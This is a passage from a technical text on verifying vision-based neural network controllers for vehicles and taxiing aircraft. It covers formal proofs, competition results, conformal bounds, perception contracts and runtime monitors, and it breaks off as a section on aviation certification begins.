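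If b instead varies from −0.6 to 0.6, the sum a + b runs from −0.2 to 1.2, a range that includes zero, where ReLU bends. The verifier encloses the curve between two straight lines. The upper line for a + b is 0.857(a + b + 0.2), and the other neuron has a similar one. Adding the two upper lines gives an upper bound of 0.857(2a + 0.4), which is at most 1.37. The true maximum is 1.2, so these bounds cannot prove that the output stays below 1.3, although it does.

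Branch-and-bound closes this gap by splitting the problem into cases. In each case, every neuron is either on (its sum is positive) or off.

| Neuron a + b | Neuron a − b | Output | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2a | 1.2 |
| on | off | a + b | 1.2 |
| off | on | a − b | 1.2 |
| off | off | impossible, because the sums add up to 2a | |

The network is linear within each case, so the bounds are exact and the proof succeeds. Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 20 such neurons can produce about a million. Verifiers keep the number down by tightening the straight-line bounds and by no longer splitting a case once its bound proves the property.

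With the wider range of brightness, the network is no longer invariant. At a = 0.4, the output is 0.8 when b = 0 and 1.0 when b = 0.6. A verifier checking whether the output always equals 2a would return a counterexample such as a = 0.4, b = 0.6, which engineers can use to find the fault.

### Verifying the late layers of an Audi network

Cheng and colleagues studied an Audi network that computes a car's next waypoint and orientation from camera images, as a backup for another system. Such networks can have millions of neurons, too many for the exact verification methods the researchers used, so they verified only the layers near the output. They used a trained detector to represent the condition that the image had to meet.

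1. People label training images according to whether the road bends right. The team trains a detector to predict these labels from the values in one late layer, and requires it to be correct on every training image.
2. The team records the lowest and highest value of each neuron in that layer over the training images. In some cases it also records the lowest and highest difference between neighbouring neurons. These limits enclose a region with flat sides, a polyhedron.
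3. A solver searches the polyhedron for a point at which the detector reports a right-hand bend and the remaining layers steer far to the left.
4. In service, a runtime monitor checks that each new image's values fall inside the polyhedron, and warns if they do not.

Every image passes through the chosen layer. If the solver finds no point in the polyhedron where the detector reports a right-hand bend while the network steers far left, then no image whose values at that layer lie inside the polyhedron can produce that combination. The proof therefore does not have to analyse the earlier layers.

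The differences between neighbouring neurons matter because separate limits on each neuron allow combinations of values that no training image produced. For example, if two neurons both range from 0 to 1 but are always nearly equal, separate limits would still allow one to be 0 while the other is 1. Cheng and colleagues found that separate limits were often not enough for a useful proof.

The images came from one segment of the German A9 motorway, in varied weather and lanes. The team proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. It could not prove that the network never suggests going straight on in such a bend, which would also take a car out of its lane. The team suspects that a limitation of the network is the reason, but the polyhedron may also have contained points that no real image produces. In that case, a better description of the layer might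 have allowed a proof.

The proof depends on the detector as well as the monitor. If γ is the probability that an image has the property but the detector misses it, Cheng and colleagues claim a guarantee with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network's output is safe on any training images the detector missed. This probability can look reassuringly high when the property is rare. If one image in 1,000 shows an obstacle and the detector misses half of those images, γ is 0.05% and the guarantee holds with probability 99.95%, but the proof leaves out half of the images it was meant to cover.

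The detector and the steering output also both depend on the earlier layers, so an error there can affect both. If glare makes the chosen layer represent a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, the detector reports no right-hand bend, and the network can steer left without contradicting the proof. The monitor will not catch this error if the layer's values resemble those of an ordinary left-hand bend.

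### Conditions that the late layers no longer hold

The team could not train a useful detector for some properties. A detector for traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the bottleneck effect, in which a network with a small output discards unrelated information in its late layers. Saxe and colleagues had already shown that ordinary training does not always discard information in this way. The detector may also have missed information that was still there.

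If a layer no longer carries a piece of information, no proof about the later layers can use that information as a condition. To prove a rule such as "never move left when a car is alongside", the solver must be able to tell which of the layer's values come from images with a car alongside. If images with and without the car produce the same values, the solver has to prove that the network never moves left at all, which is false for a useful network.

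If the detector never reports the car, no point meets the condition, so the solver finds no dangerous point and the proof succeeds without showing anything about traffic. Engineers should check that some points in the polyhedron satisfy the condition.

Training for invariance therefore makes some properties easier to prove. If the code for the offset holds no information about the sun, a proof over all its values needs no separate case for each sun angle. But a requirement that applies only in low sun cannot be stated using that code alone. Engineers can get the missing information by attaching the detector to an earlier layer, which means verifying more of the network, or to the remainder code of a split representation. They should list the conditions in their safety requirements before deciding what the network may discard.

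### Proofs over generated images

A generative model produces images from known conditions, so no detector is needed. Katz and colleagues used one with a version of TaxiNet. They collected 10,000 simulated images along 200 metres of runway, with offsets up to 11 metres and heading errors up to 30 degrees. They trained a generator to produce an image from the offset, the heading and two extra numbers between −1 and 1.

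The team then connected the generator to the controller, so the combined network had four inputs instead of an image's 128 pixels. They divided the possible offsets and headings into small cells, bounded the steering angle for each cell and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that, for every image the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and approaches the centre within a few seconds.

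This required several simplifications. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that the original colour images were 200 by 360 pixels, while the controller used grey images of 8 by 16 pixels. The first generator was too complex for the verifier, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler network to imitate it. The two extra numbers were meant to capture changes along the runway, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. The proof therefore does not address the changes in sunlight that caused failures in Fremont and colleagues' tests.

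Katz and colleagues measure the gap between real and generated images by using the verifier to find, for each training image, the closest image the generator can produce. A large distance shows that the proof doesn't cover that training image, but a small distance is weaker evidence that it does, because the generated image can have a low total pixel error and still lack the thin centreline.

The extra inputs of such a generator have no definite physical meaning, so a range of −1 to 1 does not correspond to a clear range of weather. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes these inputs because they can produce image variations that the real camera never would. But with only one image per position, the lighting never varies, so the model cannot be used to show that a controller ignores it.

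In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) instead give each extra input a physical meaning, such as a range of lighting. The vehicle's state determines the image's geometry, and the extra inputs change only its appearance. This resembles Achille and Soatto's division of an image into task and nuisance, with the nuisance limited to quantities engineers have named. Their model reproduced unseen simulator images more faithfully than earlier generators with up to 130 times as many parameters.

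They tested their proof method on an emergency braking system. With grey images, an earlier verifier had left 38% of the starting states undecided. The new method decided all of them, either proving a group of states safe or finding a failure in it. With colour images, for which no earlier results existed, it decided more than 80%. The method lets the lighting change freely at every time step, so it also covers sequences that flicker more than real light does. Akinwande and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies to the real vehicle only as far as the image model is faithful.

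### Driving controllers and an autoencoder

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) use an autoencoder in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their method, SEVIN, works on 80-by-64-pixel grayscale images from the CARLA driving simulator.

1. An encoder compresses each image to eight numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them.
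2. The program groups the codes by steering action, for example all those for a right turn.
3. It encloses typical codes from each group in a polyhedron and enlarges it slightly.
4. It connects the decoder to the steering network, and a verifier bounds the steering over the whole polyhedron.

The team tested two steering networks against five requirements, two about the direction of steering and three about keeping the steering within a given range. For the tests with altered images, the team trained new autoencoders on both clean and altered images. The table shows how many requirements the verifier proved.

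| Images | NvidiaNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness 80–120% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness 60–140% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness 50–150% | not tested | 3 of 5 |
| Motion blur of 1–2 pixels | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Motion blur of 3–4 pixels | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Motion blur of 5–6 pixels | not tested | 5 of 5 |

All three NvidiaNet failures were on the requirement that steering stay between 0.1 and 0.4. At the widest range of brightness, ResNet18 failed this requirement and one of the direction requirements.

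Nearly every proof took less than a second. Verifying the two direction requirements on pixels, with brightness changes, took 3.2 to 5.0 seconds, about seven to eleven times as long as with SEVIN. The two approaches cover different sets of images, so the faster proofs with SEVIN don't provide the same guarantee.

SEVIN assumes that the controller steers almost the same for a real image as for its reconstruction, with a target difference of about 1%. Tests on recorded images can measure this difference, but SEVIN does not prove the assumption for other images. Its theorem relates codes to the images the decoder produces from them, so it would extend to all real images only if the decoder could reproduce those images.

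The polyhedron may also omit many ordinary images. Parameshwaran and Wang build it from codes within two standard deviations of the group's average and then enlarge it. In one dimension, that range would cover 95% of a Gaussian distribution. In eight dimensions, if the components are independent and have the same standard deviation, only about 14% of codes lie that close to the average.

It is also unclear how the method groups the images. The text describes labels recorded from the simulator's autopilot, but the formula uses the controller's own output. If the method follows the formula, a proof shows that the controller behaves consistently across a group, not that it steers correctly.

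### Current limits on size and speed

The annual competition VNN-COMP is the best guide to what verification tools can handle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 30 sets.

The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The table shows its results on some of the image problems and the average time limit per problem.

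| Problems | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing, generated images | 203,000 | 4 | 15 min | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance to a vehicle, generated images | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 17 min | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Camera movement (MetaRoom) | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 3.5 min | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
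| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Small photographs, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Full photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The taxiing problems use the generator and controller of Katz and colleagues. In each problem, a tool must determine whether the output stays close to a linear function of the aircraft's position and the generator's extra inputs. Nine of the tools solved all 60 problems, so proofs about this small network are now routine.

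A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool proved all 18 VGG16 problems, some of which allow only a single pixel to change, but left 77 of 200 undecided for transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. For traffic signs, where the largest permitted changes were 15 steps on a scale of 255, no tool proved any case.

Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that classify small photographs into ten categories. The proofs cover changes to every pixel, up to the given limit.

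| Network | Pixel limit | Correct | Proved correct | Undecided after 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At the lower limit, the wide network classified more photographs correctly, but the verifier could prove its results for fewer of them. Raising the limit to 8/255, which is still less than a 5% change in brightness, reduced both networks' accuracy by more than 26 percentage points.

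VNN-LIB 2.0, the version of the competition's problem format released in 2026, can express relations between two runs of the same network, which the old format could not. This is useful for testing invariance because engineers can now ask for a proof of the same relation that metamorphic weather tests check, though they still have to specify which pairs of images the relation should cover.

### Randomised smoothing

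Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's layers, so it can handle networks of any size. Jeong and colleagues used it to certify a classifier against small pixel changes. It can also work for an offset estimate and changes in brightness.

1. Add thousands of random brightness shifts to one image, drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1.
2. Run the network on each version and use the median as the offset estimate.
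3. Find the 16th and 84th percentiles of the individual estimates, for example 1.9 and 2.1 metres.

If the light then changes by up to 0.1 in either direction, the median stays between 1.9 and 2.1 metres, apart from sampling error. An event with a probability of 84% under a Gaussian still has a probability of at least 50% after the Gaussian shifts by one standard deviation. So at least half of the new estimates are still below 2.1 metres, and by the same argument at least half are above 1.9. For a change of up to 0.2, the limits are the 2.3rd and 97.7th percentiles, which are further apart.

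The guarantee applies to the median, not to the original network. A vehicle that used 1,000 versions of each image at 30 images per second would need to run the network 30,000 times per second. Engineers can instead analyse recorded images in advance, but each result then covers only one scene.

The method also requires changes to add up, so brightening an image by 0.1 and then by 0.05 must give the same result as brightening it by 0.15. This fails where low sun has already turned part of the image white, because those pixels cannot get any brighter. Rotations have a similar problem because each one recalculates the pixels and loses some detail.

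For camera movement, the random views must come from a model of the scene. Ladner and colleagues cite smoothing methods for this case by the researchers who proposed the MetaRoom problems.

### What a proof leaves out

Suppose a team proves that, for images generated by a particular model, a network estimates an aircraft's offset on a taxiway to within 0.3 metres. The proof covers every combination of offsets up to 8 metres and lighting within a stated range, including combinations nobody tested. It does not cover water on the lens or a crossing runway that the image model cannot generate. It also does not show whether an error of 0.3 metres is small enough for the aircraft.

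The proof and the vehicle can also differ in their arithmetic, because many verification methods treat numbers as exact while a computer rounds them. An output very close to a limit may therefore meet the requirement in the proof but violate it in the vehicle. Ladner and colleagues found this problem when checking counterexamples, and kept the same software version and hardware to make their results repeatable. A team can leave a margin for rounding by proving a limit of 0.29 metres when the requirement is 0.3 metres.

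Verifiers also have bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the organisers counted one incorrect answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. The organisers counted no incorrect answers from the runner-up, Vibecheck, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but organisers usually discover a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer problems, one tool reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the next best reported 123. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, had removed the cases for which it found counterexamples, so we cannot tell from the results whether the extra 77 proofs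 are correct. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

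## Bounding the risk of the whole vehicle

A proven limit of 0.3 metres on the network's offset error does not by itself guarantee that the aircraft stays within 1.5 metres of the centreline. That also depends on the controller, the wind and how the errors change over time.

Suppose the estimate is badly wrong in 1% of frames. In ten minutes of taxiing at 30 frames per second, 180 of the 18,000 frames are bad. If they are scattered, each one disturbs the steering for a thirtieth of a second before the next good frame corrects it. If they are consecutive, they last six seconds. In that time, an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second and pointing 3 degrees off the line drifts 30 × sin 3° ≈ 1.6 metres. The error rate is the same in both cases, but only the consecutive errors take the aircraft past its limit.

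Consecutive errors are common because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. Errors also depend on where the vehicle is. TaxiNet failed repeatedly where another runway crossed the markings, and averaging the errors over the whole runway would hide this.

The controller then turns errors into movement, which changes the next images the network receives. If every estimate is 0.5 metres too far to the right, the controller settles the aircraft 0.5 metres to the left of the line. If the network is less accurate away from the line, one error can lead to larger ones. A test set recorded by a careful driver contains few images taken off the line, so the error rate measured on it may not apply once the network is steering.

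### Perception contracts

A perception contract states which estimates are acceptable for each true state of the vehicle. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions over a set of safe states:

- **Conformance:** in every safe state and every permitted environment, the network's estimate is one that the contract allows.
- **Correctness:** from every safe state, any allowed estimate leads the controller to another safe state.

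A simplified taxiway shows how this works. Let y be the offset in metres, positive to the right, and ŷ the estimate. At each step the controller moves the aircraft back by a fifth of the estimated offset, and the wind w pushes it by up to 0.1 metres either way:

y_next = y − 0.2ŷ + w.

This ignores heading. The safe states are offsets of up to 1.5 metres on either side. The loosest possible contract allows every estimate that keeps y_next within that range.

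| True offset | Allowed estimates |
|---|---|
| 0 m | −7 to 7 m |
| 1 m right | −2 to 12 m |
| 1.5 m right | 0.5 to 14.5 m |

On the centreline, even a 7-metre error does no immediate harm, because one step moves the aircraft by only 1.4 metres. At the right-hand edge, an estimate that is 1.1 metres too small can take the aircraft over the limit, while one that is too large makes it steer back harder. Average error is a poor measure of risk because it doesn't account for where the aircraft is or the direction of the error.

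A simpler contract, which is also sufficient, limits the error to 1 metre everywhere. The safety proof then goes step by step:

1. The aircraft starts within 1.5 metres of the line.
2. By conformance, the estimate is within 1 metre of the true offset.
3. By correctness, the next offset is at most 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 = 1.5 metres.
4. The aircraft is still within the limit, so the same argument applies to the next step, and to every step after it.

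Engineers can check correctness by calculation, because equations can describe the controller and the vehicle. Conformance is harder to establish because it concerns the network and every image the camera might record. Engineers can prove conformance for generated images, but for real images they usually have to settle for a statistical bound.

### A bound from 999 errors

Conformal prediction turns a list of past errors into a bound on the next one.

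1. Collect 999 images that played no part in training, each with a measured offset.
2. Run the network on each image and record the size of its error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the 950th smallest, for example 0.42 metres.

The error on one new image has at least a 95% probability of being no more than 0.42 metres. This is because adding the new error to the list makes 1,000 errors, and if the new one is equally likely to take any position, it has a 950 in 1,000 chance of being among the first 950. In general, for N past errors and an accepted risk α, the bound is the past error at position (N + 1)(1 − α), with the position rounded up to a whole number.

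The argument holds for any network and any error distribution, Gaussian or not. However, the 95% is an average over possible sets of 999 images, so the bound from a particular set might cover 94% or 96% of new cases.

The argument requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent cases drawn from the same conditions are exchangeable. Neighbouring video frames are not exchangeable with a frame from another day, so engineers should draw each case from a separate run.

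The assumption fails when the weather changes. If all 999 images show clear weather and the next shows fog, the new error is no longer equally likely to take any position and may nearly always come last. The formula still gives 0.42 metres, and nothing in the calculation shows that this figure no longer applies.

Including fog in the calibration set restores the guarantee only on average. If a tenth of the images are foggy, a bound that covers every clear image and half of the foggy ones still achieves 95% coverage. A team that needs 95% coverage in fog has to calibrate separately on foggy images.

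### From one frame to a whole run

A 95% bound for one frame is of little use to a vehicle that processes thousands. In a run of 100 frames, the probability that at least one error exceeds its bound is at most the sum of the 100 separate probabilities, whether or not the errors are independent. To keep the total to at most 5%, each frame may contribute only 0.05%, so each needs a 99.95% bound.

The formula then requires (N + 1) × 0.0005 to be at least 1, so N must be at least 1,999. With exactly 1,999 calibration runs, the bound for each frame is the largest error in any run at that frame, which may be too large to be useful.

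Engineers can instead treat a whole run as one case and record its largest error. With 999 runs, the 950th smallest of these maxima has a 95% probability of bounding the error in every frame of a new run. But a short difficult stretch can then determine the bound for the entire route.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, divide the vehicle's possible states into regions. They record each run's largest error in each region, calculate a separate error bound for each region, and share the total risk among the regions. A search algorithm chooses the region boundaries and each region's share of the risk. A second program then computes every state the vehicle could reach if the errors stay within these bounds.

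On the simplified taxiway, suppose the bound is 1.2 metres where another runway crosses and 0.3 metres elsewhere, each with 97.5% probability. If we apply 1.2 metres everywhere, wind adds 0.5 metres, so the possible offset grows towards 1.7 metres and the proof fails. With separate bounds, an aircraft that started near the line is at most 0.8 metres from the line when it reaches the crossing. If the crossing lasts five steps, the offset grows to at most 1.41 metres, so the aircraft stays within its limit with at least 95% probability.

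Geng and colleagues tested their method on Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images. The team simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps, using half to choose the regions and bounds and half to test them. They compared their method with an existing one that varies the bound over time instead of by region.

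With seven regions, the total width of the reachable ranges was 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best time-based version. The bounds held in 95.2% of test runs, against a target of 95%. Computing them took 256 hours, compared with 48, because when a range of states straddles a boundary, the computation has to follow it on both sides.

In a second test, a model racing car used laser scans to take a corner. The new method proved that the car stays at least 21.0 centimetres from the walls, compared with 20.0 for the time-based method, and the total area of the reachable sets hardly changed. Regions therefore help most when errors differ greatly from place to place.

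The team trained the Mountain Car network on sharp images and calibrated it on blurred ones. The guarantee still held because the test images were blurred in the same way. Calibration can compensate for a difference between training and deployment only if the calibration data match the conditions in deployment.

### Restricting the controller's actions

A bound can also limit what the controller does during operation. The system in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* follows a taxiway centreline, with 15 possible combinations of offset and heading. For each image, the network outputs a set of combinations that should include the true one with a chosen probability. A filter called a shield then permits only actions that are safe for every combination in the set.

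If the set contains "left" and "far left", the shield permits a right turn. If it contains "far left" and "far right", there may be no safe action, in which case the vehicle would have to stop or hand over to a pilot.

Raising the required probability from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the sets larger. The vehicle less often left the taxiway or turned too far, but it got stuck more often. At 95%, it got stuck rarely enough to complete more runs than a system whose shield relied on a single estimate, but at the higher settings it completed fewer.

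The paper proves a limit on the total risk only when perception is perfect and the vehicle never gets stuck. Even then, the limit rises quickly with the number of steps. At the strictest setting in the experiments, each action is allowed a risk of up to 10%, so the limit after 30 steps is 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%, which is almost no protection.

For imperfect perception, the team's calibration data leave a gap. The team placed a simulated robot at random positions, but a shielded vehicle visits some positions more often than others, so the calibration images are not exchangeable with the images in service. As future work, the paper proposes collecting new images with the shield running, recalibrating and repeating. Geng and colleagues avoided the problem by recording their runs with the final controller in the loop. A team that later changes the controller needs to recalibrate, even if the network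 stays the same.

### Checking a guarantee in a new place

Before moving a vehicle to another airport, a team needs to know whether its old safety evidence still applies there. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) combines the original safety calculation with a test of whether it does.

1. Divide the vehicle's possible states into small tiles and count how often each estimate occurs in each tile.
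2. Put a confidence interval around each of these frequencies, to allow for the limited data.
3. Calculate the probability of a safe run, assuming the worst frequencies within the intervals.
4. Collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely it is that the new frequencies also lie within the intervals.

The result is a nested statement, such as "with 70% confidence, the vehicle is safe in at least 58% of runs". These numbers are close to those calculated for a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. In the original environment, the vehicle succeeded in every recorded run, but the calculation could guarantee only 58%. Confidence that the model still applied was between 65% and 78%, although the environment had not changed.

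The team added a large constant error to the estimates in ten environments. Success fell to between 2.5% and 51%, and the confidence was zero in all ten, so the method detected large changes. The team left out smaller changes because it could not establish whether they lay outside the model.

The confidence figure is a median over all tiles. If the new airport differs only at one badly marked crossing, most tiles will match and the median will barely change. The paper's formal guarantee relies on a more conservative measure, which the team found too sensitive to tiles with little data. For a taxiway, engineers should at least report the value for the worst well-sampled tile alongside the median.

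### An emergency-braking case

Some parts of a vehicle are easier to verify than its camera network, and a safety argument can use this. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, built a tool that combines proofs, tests and stated assumptions into one bound. Their main example is a car that must brake before it gets too close to the vehicle ahead. Its contracts form a chain:

- the perception system reports the distance to within a given error
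- the controller brakes fully if the reported distance is too short
- full braking reduces the speed by a given amount

The perception system takes the median of three distances, from a radar, a laser sensor and a camera network. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are close to the truth, so the median must be close too, however wrong the camera network is. The team proved this, so they did not need to test those conditions, which made up 35% of the cases. They spent all their simulation time on the other 65%.

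After eight hours, the combined method had shown with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the system as a whole for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55%, which the combined method had passed within 15 minutes. For a drone flying along a wall, the combined method gave a bound of 99.81%, compared with 99.61% from testing the whole system.

The braking bound would still permit a failure in one of every 18 cases, far too many for a road. This is partly because of how the tool combines risks. The team assumed that the brakes perform as specified 99% of the time, so perception testing alone could not raise the overall bound above 99%. The tool also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent.

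The "camera network" in this test was simulated by adding a little random noise to the true distance. The example therefore shows how the method combines evidence, but not how a real network would perform. None of the recent studies described here reports a run on a real vehicle.

| Study | Vehicle | What replaced real sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Mountain Car, model racing car | Rendered images, laser scans of a modelled track |
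| *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* | Small robot on a taxiway | Images from the Gazebo simulator |
| Peper and colleagues | Target-reaching task, Mountain Car | Random position errors, rendered images with noise |
| Vin and colleagues | Braking car, drone | True values with modelled errors |
| Miao and colleagues | Car with lane keeping and cruise control | Images from the CARLA simulator |

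### What a clean record can show

Suppose a vehicle completes N independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate per trial is p, the probability of this record is (1 − p)^N. If we treat rates that make the record less than 5% likely as implausible, the largest plausible rate satisfies (1 − p)^N = 0.05. For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/N, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
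|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million |

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/N, so the team would need over 50% more trials to reach the original limit. Vin and colleagues calculate their test bounds with an exact version of this method, which works for any number of failures.

To show that a car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres, a fleet would have to drive 300 million kilometres without one. A hundred cars averaging 50 km/h day and night would need nearly seven years. Retraining the network during that time would change the system under test, so the earlier kilometres would no longer count in full. Road mileage alone therefore cannot establish very low failure rates before a vehicle goes on sale.

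Simulation can provide millions of trials, but they bound the failure rate only in the simulator. In real driving, contract violations are more practical to bound than crashes because they are much more frequent. Showing that they occur less than once per 10,000 kilometres takes 30,000 kilometres of driving without a violation. The team then needs a separate argument about how often a violation leads to a crash.

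The trials must also resemble the conditions the vehicles will meet in service. A fleet that never drives in fog provides no evidence about fog, however far it drives. Such assumptions often go unstated. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control and verification of physical systems. Only 8.5% of the labels assigned to these assumptions concerned sensing or perception, although safety was the most common guarantee.

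### Monitoring during operation

A runtime monitor checks whether the assumptions behind the safety argument still hold. The simplest monitors look for physically impossible changes. An aircraft moving at 5 metres per second cannot shift sideways by 2 metres between two frames, so a jump of that size in the position estimate must be an error. This check misses errors that build up slowly. A monitor can also compare the position estimate with satellite positioning, or use a rain sensor to detect weather outside the operational design domain.

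Out-of-distribution detection, also called novelty detection, scores how unusual each image is. The score may be the distance between the image's code and the nearest familiar codes, the error in reconstructing the image, or the disagreement among several networks. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Conformal prediction can set that threshold. If engineers use the 990th smallest score from 999 familiar images as the threshold, a new familiar image has at most a 1% chance of causing a false alarm. At 30 frames per second, that could mean a false alarm about every three seconds. Limiting false alarms to one every ten hours requires a rate of at most one in 1.08 million frames, and therefore at least 1,079,999 calibration images. Engineers can instead require the alarm to persist for a second, but they need to test how much this helps on complete runs, because scores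 from successive frames are not independent.

The safety calculation should include the permitted delay before braking as well as the permitted error, because a vehicle can keep drifting off course until it stops. Suppose an aircraft is pointing 3 degrees off the line when glare blinds the camera. At 5 metres per second, it travels 5 metres during a one-second delay and another 12.5 while braking at 1 metre per second squared. It drifts 0.9 metres sideways over those 17.5 metres, so it stays within its 1.5-metre limit only if it started less than 0.6 metres off the line on the side it is drifting towards.

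A novelty detector can flag images that the network handles correctly and miss familiar-looking ones that it gets wrong. It would miss the runway marking that one network mistook for a centreline, because the marking looks ordinary. Engineers would like to monitor the contract itself, but that requires the true offset, which the vehicle does not know.

Miao and colleagues avoid this by reversing the contract, which maps each true state to the estimates it could produce. Their program finds the true states that could have produced the current estimate and gives the controller the most dangerous one. If a distance estimate of 20 metres could come from any true distance between 12 and 25, the car brakes as if the vehicle ahead were 12 metres away.

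They tested this in 54 simulated scenarios, combining three road shapes, six weather settings and three controllers. With exact positions from the simulator, the car was safe in all 54. With two neural networks detecting the lane and the vehicle ahead, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and lengthened the journeys by 2.8% on average.

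In the remaining 12 scenarios, the true state fell outside the set of possible states, so the proof no longer applied. The program learns these sets from data, and on unseen data they contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If misses were independent, a run of 100 frames would almost certainly include one. Either the misses cluster, or many of the 33 successful runs stayed safe despite misses that the proof doesn't cover.

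The proof also assumes that any action safe in the most dangerous state is safe in all the others. This is reasonable for braking but not always for steering. If the possible states include 1.4 metres left of the line and 1.2 metres right of it, the program steers right, which is the wrong direction if the aircraft is actually on the right.

### Can a network discard a condition and still detect it?

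Training for invariance appears to conflict with monitoring. Let n indicate whether an image shows clear weather or snow, and suppose the code z satisfies I(z;n) = 0. If a monitor computes its alarm a from z alone, the data processing inequality gives I(a;n) ≤ I(z;n) = 0, so the alarm is equally likely in snow and in clear weather. A monitor that raises false alarms on 1% of clear images therefore detects only 1% of snowy ones.

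The mathematics is correct, but I(z;n) = 0 must hold for the conditions that the monitor has to detect, and training can enforce it only for conditions in the training data. If the domain excludes snow and the team never trained on it, invariance training doesn't guarantee what codes snow will produce. They may be very unusual, in which case a monitor reading z could detect them. They could also be ordinary, as in the Audi study, where a check on neuron values would miss glare that made one bend resemble another.

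The argument also does not fully apply to conditions that hide the line, such as the glare at dusk in the earlier example. In these conditions, a sufficient code keeps a "cannot tell" value that a monitor can read directly. Exact invariance would remove that value, so it is better to require z to ignore the light whenever the line is visible.

That leaves conditions, such as light snow, that do not hide the line but are still outside the domain. The offset estimate may remain accurate, so the offset code need not record the snow. The vehicle still needs to detect it, because snow changes braking distances and the team has no evidence of how accurate the estimate is in snow.

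A split representation keeps this information in the remainder code r, which a monitor can read but the offset estimate does not use. If z and r together determine the image exactly, they retain all of its information about the weather. The monitor should read both codes, since z and r may each be ordinary when their combination is unusual.

Real encoders do not rebuild images exactly. Because r is also learned from familiar images, it may omit details that never varied in them. The experimental evidence is encouraging but limited. Jeong and colleagues' novelty detector improved on small photographs when it also checked r, but it still rated a random familiar image as more unusual than a random novel one about 13% of the time.

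The two codes usually share their early layers, so one fault can affect both. Suppose the monitor misses 5% of departures from the domain, and the offset estimate is dangerously wrong in 10% of all departures. If these failures are independent, both occur in 0.5% of departures. If they tend to occur on the same images, the figure can be as high as 5%. A monitor with its own encoder or a different type of sensor makes shared failures less likely, but it requires more computation and adds another component to verify.

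A taxiway team can test which arrangement it needs. It records images in snow, keeps them out of training, and builds three monitors, one each for z, r and the raw image. It sets each monitor's threshold to give the same false alarm rate on familiar runs, then compares how much of the snow each one detects and how quickly. The team should also count the runs in which the offset error exceeds the contract's limit but the monitor raises no alarm, because the controller then gets no warning.

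## Seeking approval for aircraft

Before an aircraft can use the taxiway network in service, a regulator has to accept the evidence that the network is safe. The regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Both start from rules written for hand-coded software.

### What the software rules require

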